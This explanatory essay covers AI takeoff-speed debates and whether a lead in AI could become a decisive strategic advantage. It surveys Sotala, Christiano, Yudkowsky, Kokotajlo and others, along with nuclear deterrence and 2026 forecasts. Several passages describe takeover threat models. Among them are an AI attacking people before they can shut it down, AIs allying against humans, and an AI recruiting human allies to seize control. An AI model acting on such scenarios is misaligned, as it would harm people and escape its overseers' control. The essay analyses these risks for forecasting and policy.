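In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Kaj Sotala (2016) argues that an AI could dominate only if its ability to attack exceeded humanity's ability to defend itself. If attacking is easier than defending, the AI might need only a fairly small edge in one crucial area, which it could gain without a fast takeoff.

Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers usually benefit from new technology before defenders do. Attackers adapt faster, need to succeed only once and do not have to obey the law. But Schneier adds that society still usually wins because attackers cannot do enough damage to bring it down. An AI would have to do far more harm than past attackers to change that.

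An AI's goals would affect how capable it needed to be to gain control. An AI that cared only about calculating digits of pi could use destructive methods, whereas one that cared about the happiness of living people would have to gain control without killing many of them. The second task probably takes more skill, so an AI with partly good values might need to be more capable before it became dangerous.

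An AI that destroyed civilisation would lose the power stations and factories that keep it running, so Sotala argues that it would need to be able to rebuild them. It might attack anyway if it expected people to shut it down first. A commenter on his essay points out that this restraint will weaken as people automate more of their infrastructure, because an AI could then keep running without human workers.

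Another commenter describes a slower route in which AIs become better than people at more and more jobs until they dominate the economy. People could lose control this way without any single AI or company pulling ahead of the rest.

Sotala's argument makes the length of takeoff a less reliable guide to danger, because an AI could suddenly gain a lead in a particular kind of attack even if its general ability rose gradually. However, he does not show that such a lead would be decisive, and his need-to-rebuild condition rules out many of the cases where attacking looks easiest.

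### How far behind rivals are in 2026

The leading AI developers appear to have only a short head start, judging by publicly released models. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the lag stayed at four months while progress became ten times as fast, it would amount to more than three years of progress at today's pace.

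The gap between released models may also be shorter than the real one. Outsiders cannot copy ideas from models they have never seen, such as the three unreleased ones in METR's study of Anthropic. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. If they did, outsiders could no longer tell how far ahead the leaders were by comparing released models.

Stealing the weights could remove most of a lead at once, because the thief would get the finished AI without paying for the training or finding the ideas behind it. *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead* describes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that American work on AI safety will be mostly irrelevant if others can steal the weights of an AGI.

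But a rival that stole the leader's best AI would still need chips to improve it. In the research equation used earlier, a company with three times as many chips makes progress about 1.9 times as fast if λ is 0.6. If the rival has a third as many chips as the leader, then a year after the theft it will have made only about as much progress as the leader made in the first six months, so the leader will again be about six months ahead. The rival could steal the next model too, but it would have to get past better security.

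Chips are harder to copy than software, and a few companies own a large share of them, so a lead in chips could last longer than a lead in ideas. Large installations of chips are also visible and fixed in place, so a government can find and seize them. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. A government might try to steal a foreign project, or destroy one it couldn't steal.

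### Military leads and nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, compares such a lead to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had better sensors, aircraft and guided weapons. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. According to the essay, 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis.

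The Gulf War example shows how a technological lead of ordinary size can decide a battle. It is weaker evidence that such a lead could bring world domination, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition stopped after driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Winter-Levy cites Vietnam and the Taliban as cases where the United States had clear technological superiority but could not impose its political preferences.

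Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle for a country that wants to dominate the others. Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's colleague at Carnegie, told Rodriguez that an attacker could try to remove this ability in three ways: destroying all the other side's weapons, disabling the systems its leaders use to give orders, or intercepting the missiles it launches in return. AI might help with each.

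Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that advanced AI would help a country enough in finding a rival's submarines and missiles. Submarines are quiet, the ocean is huge, and radar does not work well through seawater. A country that fears for its missiles can also hide them better, build decoys or move its launchers faster, often without advanced AI of its own.

The attacker would need almost perfect success. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the attacker has only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. Even with a 99 per cent chance against each, at least one submarine would survive in about one attack in ten. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

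No attacker could confirm these percentages in advance. It could test sensors and practise against its own submarines, but it could not rehearse the whole attack on its enemy without starting the war. Suppose an AI tells a president that a first strike has a 99 per cent chance of success. If the president is 80 per cent confident that the calculation is right, and thinks the chance of success is 50 per cent if it is wrong, the overall chance is only about 89 per cent. That leaves an 11 per cent chance of failure, which includes outcomes where the president's own cities are destroyed.

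Deterrence can therefore survive even if an AI has found every weapon, because the attacker also has to believe that it has. For the same reason, imperfectly hidden weapons can still deter an attack if the attacker has enough doubt that the AI has found them all.

A fast takeoff would test this protection most severely. Winter-Levy says the important question is whether AI improves a country's military position faster than its rivals adapt. Rivals would notice if a country filled the ocean with sensors or built huge missile defences, but they could become vulnerable without knowing it if the country used AI to analyse intelligence it was already collecting. Even then, the country's own armed forces would need time to test the new system, rewrite their plans and learn to trust it.

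Most countries have no nuclear weapons of their own, so even if nuclear deterrence holds, a leader could dominate many of them without facing retaliation, unless a nuclear power protected them. A hostile AI might also be harder to deter than a government because it would have no citizens to lose, although it would still need electricity and computers that a nuclear war could destroy.

### Whether a state or a company could dominate

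Christiano finds a decisive advantage more plausible for countries than for companies. In his review, Kokotajlo quotes him as saying that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen faster as progress accelerated. Such a country already has an army, a large economy and control over its own territory.

A company would start from a much smaller base. In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Christiano pointed out that a project with a budget of $1 billion that became 10,000 times as productive would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. If it became only 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

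AI companies have grown a great deal since then. To match a world economy of $100 trillion, a project with $1 billion would need a 100,000-fold increase in productivity, while one with OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 would need a 2,000-fold increase. Another participant pointed out that a company could dominate the economy without matching all of it, if it could control the parts that mattered most.

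Christiano thought other people would be more likely to seize a very productive company's assets than to let it take theirs. He saw a greater danger in the relative value of resources changing suddenly. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent if its kind of research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else. That would require an abrupt jump in AI that the rest of the world had not expected. Investors and governments have now spent heavily on AI for several years, so they would be less likely to miss a change that large.

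Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of a government from within instead of fighting it. He cites the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires as an example of a small group taking over a much larger one. Other participants objected that the Spaniards had many local allies and that the diseases they brought killed much of the population. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also find allies, for example by advising one side in a human conflict. The Spanish cases support his claim that a small group can win by exploiting divisions among its opponents, but they don't show how often that works, because most small groups that try to seize an empire leave little historical record.

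Chan and colleagues, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic, argue in a September 2026 paper that existing checks on power work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. People with secret or privileged access to the best AI could threaten institutions inside their own country. Later, if AI ran important parts of the state, anyone trying to seize power would need the cooperation of fewer people.

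Infocom, a Greek technology news site, reported that the paper warns a small lead could become decisive for "a company or a state". The paper's sentence about a modest lead refers only to states, and its discussion of secret access covers companies less directly. Infocom also notes that Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz of Microsoft signed in a personal capacity, so their companies have not endorsed the argument.

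The paper offers little evidence on how likely any of this is. It says AI could become superhuman in a few areas long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give everyone else more time. The spread of AI to other developers could preserve checks on power, and better AI could make countries safer if it helped defenders more than attackers. The paper argues most convincingly that rivals might act before anyone had a decisive advantage. A government that expected to lose its independence might threaten or attack a foreign AI project even if its fears were exaggerated.

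Governments therefore have to plan without knowing whether a small lead could become decisive. A paper by the research organisation RAND, described in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), recommends that the United States keep its options open because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown. Its proposals include ways to monitor AI developers at home and abroad, and technology to check whether countries are keeping agreements. The same measures would show how large the leader's advantage was and whether it was growing.

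A world with several closely matched developers could still lose control of its AI. In reply to comments on his review, Kokotajlo says he now worries more about powerful AI systems joining together against people than about one project defeating the rest. Christiano, who has long expected a gradual takeoff, said in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

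## Why the two sides often argue past each other

Christiano has long expected a gradual takeoff, yet he now fears that humans could lose control of AI very soon. These positions are compatible, because a gradual takeoff can still be both near and dangerous. His conversations with Yudkowsky in September 2021 show how easily people in this debate mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. The two men defined the start and end of the takeoff differently, conflated several separate claims, and trusted different kinds of evidence. Their views also implied nearly the same course of events until very late.

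### Before or after powerful AI

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is the transcript of an online discussion of Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds*. The essay describes a fast takeoff as one in which economic growth goes from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without stopping at 30 per cent. Yudkowsky said he instead expected growth to stay near 5 per cent until a superintelligence killed everyone within seconds, so nobody would ever see growth of 3,000 per cent.

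Christiano asked how much AI would change the world before superintelligence, while Yudkowsky cared mainly about what superintelligence would do. When Christiano argued in his essay that a slightly weaker AI would earn huge profits six months earlier, Yudkowsky replied that this might be true and everyone would still die. That reply doesn't refute Christiano's claim, which gives no reason to think people would survive.

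Christiano tried to find a shared starting point and proposed the moment when AI makes the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if an AI helped design a chip that let researchers write a paper in one month instead of two, and whether journal editors would also have to work twice as fast. Christiano said he meant the field's total output, after allowing for every bottleneck.

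Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure how fast AI was progressing. He felt that it had progressed faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but he couldn't say what exactly had been faster. Christiano suggested tracking how much less compute each task needs every year, which Yudkowsky thought would be interesting but not obviously important. METR's 2026 estimate of Anthropic's pace is close to what Christiano suggested, but it covers one company instead of the whole field.

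Cotra joined Christiano and Yudkowsky in the next published conversation. She pointed out that Yudkowsky had allowed for anything from two hours to a couple of years between subhuman and superhuman AI, and that Christiano expected roughly a couple of years. Christiano ruled out two hours, because an AI that could reach superintelligence by itself in two hours would come after one that could do it in two years. Yudkowsky agreed about the order, but they disagreed about whether the slower AI would come more than two years before the faster one and so reach superintelligence first.

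Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need to reach superintelligence without human help halves every year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so on his guess an AI that needed two years would finish more than a decade before one that needed two hours existed. Yudkowsky instead expected a threshold below which an AI would never reach superintelligence by itself, and just above which it might need very little time. Their arguments about economic growth had mostly hidden this real disagreement until Cotra asked her question.

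### Several claims under one label

The essay's description of a fast takeoff also includes a decisive strategic advantage for whoever builds the first AGI, so it combines claims about continuity, speed and power. Someone who rejects one of these claims can seem to reject all three.

Yudkowsky's scenario also combined abrupt progress, rapid progress and victory by a single AI. Christiano had argued that if an AI could give its owner overwhelming power, a rival could have spent less on a weaker AI earlier and used the resulting military advantage to take the owner's assets. Yudkowsky answered that the AI he feared would have improved itself very rapidly and invented nanotechnology, and that an AI from six months earlier would not have done 95 per cent of this.

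Each of these can happen without the others. In the second conversation, Christiano described a path on which AI's output doubles once a year for several years. AI then takes over its own development, and the next two doublings take six months and then three. If the pattern continued, all the doublings after AI took over would fit into one year. Progress on this path is continuous but extremely fast at the end. Christiano thought the most extreme plausible version was one in which earlier AI had no physical effect on the economy. He called that "kind of unlikely but at least coherent".

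The two men also differed on how much the danger depended on speed. Yudkowsky said AI worried him more than bioengineering because it would become too strong too quickly for anyone to correct it. Christiano expected a slow takeoff but was still worried, because he thought it was easy to create AIs with the wrong goals by accident, a problem he considered almost unrelated to takeoff speed. He did accept that a fast takeoff would make advance preparation more useful.

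### Trends and mechanisms

Christiano first checks whether a forecast extends an existing trend, and how far into the future. Yudkowsky thinks trends result from deeper causes and can break when those causes change. They could therefore look at the same history and draw opposite conclusions about how to forecast.

One of their examples was a 1988 book in which the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike mind needs a computer capable of 10 trillion operations per second. He extended the trend in prices and calculated that such a computer would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had been right about computing power but wrong about AI, because his extrapolation left out algorithms. Christiano replied that Moravec had expected human-level AI around 2030, which was a reasonable forecast even by Yudkowsky's standards.

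Yudkowsky treats the $10 million machine as Moravec's forecast, although Moravec seems to have cared more about the cheap one. Christiano's reading makes the date depend on the price of a personal computer, though he admitted that there was little reason in advance to choose that price. Even an accurate trend gives no date for AI until someone decides which point on it matters.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar argument about Go, but this time Christiano revised his estimate. Go programs had improved by about one "stone" (a unit of playing strength) a year since 1980, and he first put DeepMind's best program five or six years ahead of that trend. Yudkowsky worried that someone could pick a measure afterwards that made the jump look small. When Christiano recalculated with Elo ratings, the program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of 200 points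 a year, that was 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on a lead of about ten years.

This was nearly twice Christiano's first estimate, so Yudkowsky had been right to question it. But they still disagreed about what a ten-year jump in Go implied for AI in general, and each could cite other technologies because there are enough past examples to support either side. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this habit of trading comparisons "reference class tennis".

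Rob Bensinger raised a deeper objection to relying on trends in a later discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Whether some undiscovered algorithm could do science as well as people without much compute is a fact about the physical world, and the usual size of past innovations can't change it. He is right, but nobody can check this directly. Past innovations are one of the few guides to how likely such an algorithm is, even if they are a poor one.

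### The search for a bet

A bet could have tested whose way of thinking worked better. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, wages, the price of compute and the revenue of AI that writes code, and let Yudkowsky choose the question. Yudkowsky mostly declined because he, like Christiano, expected most trends to continue for a few years, and he couldn't say which would break. He said that in 2015 he could not have picked out Go as the place where a trend would break. He would have preferred to bet on a large collection of trends, and Christiano was willing if they could agree on how to count the breaks.

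Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts for Codex, OpenAI's new coding system, show the difficulty. Christiano expected its revenue to climb quickly to somewhere under $10 million a year, then double every year. Yudkowsky offered to bet on "literally anything else" against that curve, and would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or taken a massive leap within two. Stagnation would not have distinguished their views, because Christiano was no more surprised than Yudkowsky by products that fail, so only a sudden jump in value would have counted against him.

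Yudkowsky did not expect many jumps in revenue, even if AI's abilities jumped, because he thought regulation would keep most clever products off the market. Christiano realised that this removed most of the predictions they could have tested. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would favour Christiano, but Yudkowsky could win a bet on it only when the world ended.

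They also tried to bet on the design of future language models. Yudkowsky expected that GPT-3's successors would need at least one large design change before they really understood things, while Christiano expected bigger models with modest changes to be enough. Christiano listed several possible changes and asked which ones were large. Judging by Yudkowsky's answers, the field was already making more than one large change a year, so nearly any future model would have contained one and Yudkowsky's prediction could hardly fail.

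The most useful result was a list of signs that each man would count against his own view. Yudkowsky said that spending more than $50 billion on a single AGI project would be weak evidence for Christiano's view. Spending $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence, perhaps 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, though that covers all of the company's work, not a single project. Christiano said he would suspect that Yudkowsky was right if AI looked very smart but added little value. Another sign for him would be huge projects in which a company like Google used AI to automate its own work without much effect on the outside economy.

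### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one dated forecast on which their probabilities differed. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of difficult problems for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. His figure was first for a separate challenge that required the AI to be open-source, but he then applied it to whether the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025.

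In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two exams of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. According to a comment under the bet, a prediction market on the question later resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed it, so Yudkowsky won the bet.

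The result was only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. He had given an AI winning gold a 16 per cent chance and Christiano had given it 8, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved to only 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour, because he had given that outcome a 92 per cent chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84. Yudkowsky would need seven wins of this size in a row to push the odds past 100 to one. Even two to one may overstate the evidence, since neither man had studied the question carefully.

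Before the result, Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. That change implies that he thought a gold was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming. But he also listed what the bet could not test:

- Few people had worked on proving theorems by computer, so a jump there would say little about crowded fields.
- There was almost no earlier trend to extend.
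- Success in the contest would have little economic value.
- Both men were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.

The forecast was not distinctive to Yudkowsky either. One commenter believed that most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 per cent, and Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet. He also said he would change his views less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. In 2025, five perfect answers were enough to reach the gold cut-off of 35 points out of 42.

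*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* later tried to fit the result to a trend. OpenAI's o3 could complete tasks that take people 20 minutes with 80 per cent reliability. If that length doubled every three months, it would reach 160 minutes after nine months, well above the 90 minutes contestants have per problem. But the three-month figure includes an adjustment for mathematics made after the result. METR's doubling time of 131 days gives about 85 minutes, which is slightly too short. Yudkowsky had complained about this kind of hindsight in 2021.

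### The forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026, Christiano said in the Hinton Lectures, a public series hosted by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AIs pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth and people would be unable to stop them. He warned that no model or past record supports an exact probability. But on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, as quoted by Zvi, he gave "something like maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if developers do not slow down.

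He had changed his mind mainly because of AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science research, and recent reports by METR and Anthropic on how fast Anthropic was progressing.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts at about the same time, also mainly because of METR's report. According to Zvi, Lifland's median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI able to take over AI research, went from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo said the intelligence explosion now seemed likely in 2027 "after all", referring to the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The group's forecasters all expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent.

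These forecasts are closer than they look. Christiano's one-in-three chance is for superintelligence, while Lifland's 2027 date is for an AI that can take over one kind of work. The group's figure for white-collar work is more comparable to Christiano's and begins at about the same level. People who started with very different pictures of takeoff now give fairly similar dates.

Christiano's forecast does not contradict his 2018 essay, which was about the order of events and gave no date for superintelligence. A reader of the Olympiad bet remarked that people had merged "slow timelines and smooth takeoff" because Christiano seemed to believe in both. His timelines are now much shorter. In early 2022 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25 per cent, and he now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year higher than that. He told Patel that his most obvious mistake had been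 to expect slower progress.

He had also never ruled out a fast takeoff. Even if every path to superintelligence within a year counted as fast, a one-in-three chance would be close to the 30 per cent he gave to a hard takeoff before the Olympiad result. Parts of his 2018 account have also held up. AI that helps moderately with AI research has come before AI that could do all of it, and the leading systems come from a crowded and expensive industry rather than from a method that nobody else was funding.

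Christiano's expectation that weaker AI would transform the economy first now looks harder to defend. If world output grows by 3 per cent a year until a superintelligence arrives in late 2027, it will have risen by only about 13 per cent in the previous four years. In 2021 Christiano thought that computer hardware and software would probably make up 10 to 20 per cent of the economy by the time AI took over its own improvement. The four largest American technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026, which is only part of that total, comes to about 0.7 per cent of world output. He once called it unlikely that AI would automate AI research before changing much else, but that case now looks much closer to the one he fears.

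Under Christiano's output test, a takeoff could still count as slow if a superintelligence took several years to build robots and factories, even though the superintelligence would have caused the growth instead of coming after it. His formal prediction would then be right, but people would not have had the warning that made the prediction reassuring.

The table splits the dispute into questions that can have different answers and lists each man's view on them at the time of the dialogues and the bet.

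| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI transform the world? | 25 per cent chance by 2040 | Probably sooner, but he gave no date |
| How long before AI that is excellent at improving AI will there be AI that is mediocre at it? | Years | Perhaps a month, or even an hour |
| Will world output grow by 10 per cent in a year before superintelligence? | Very likely | Possible, but he did not expect it |
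| Will the decisive system come from the best-funded kind of AI research? | Yes | Possibly, but important inventions often come from elsewhere |
| Could the first superintelligence overpower everyone? | Rivals with slightly weaker AI would probably act first | Yes, once it had rapidly improved itself |
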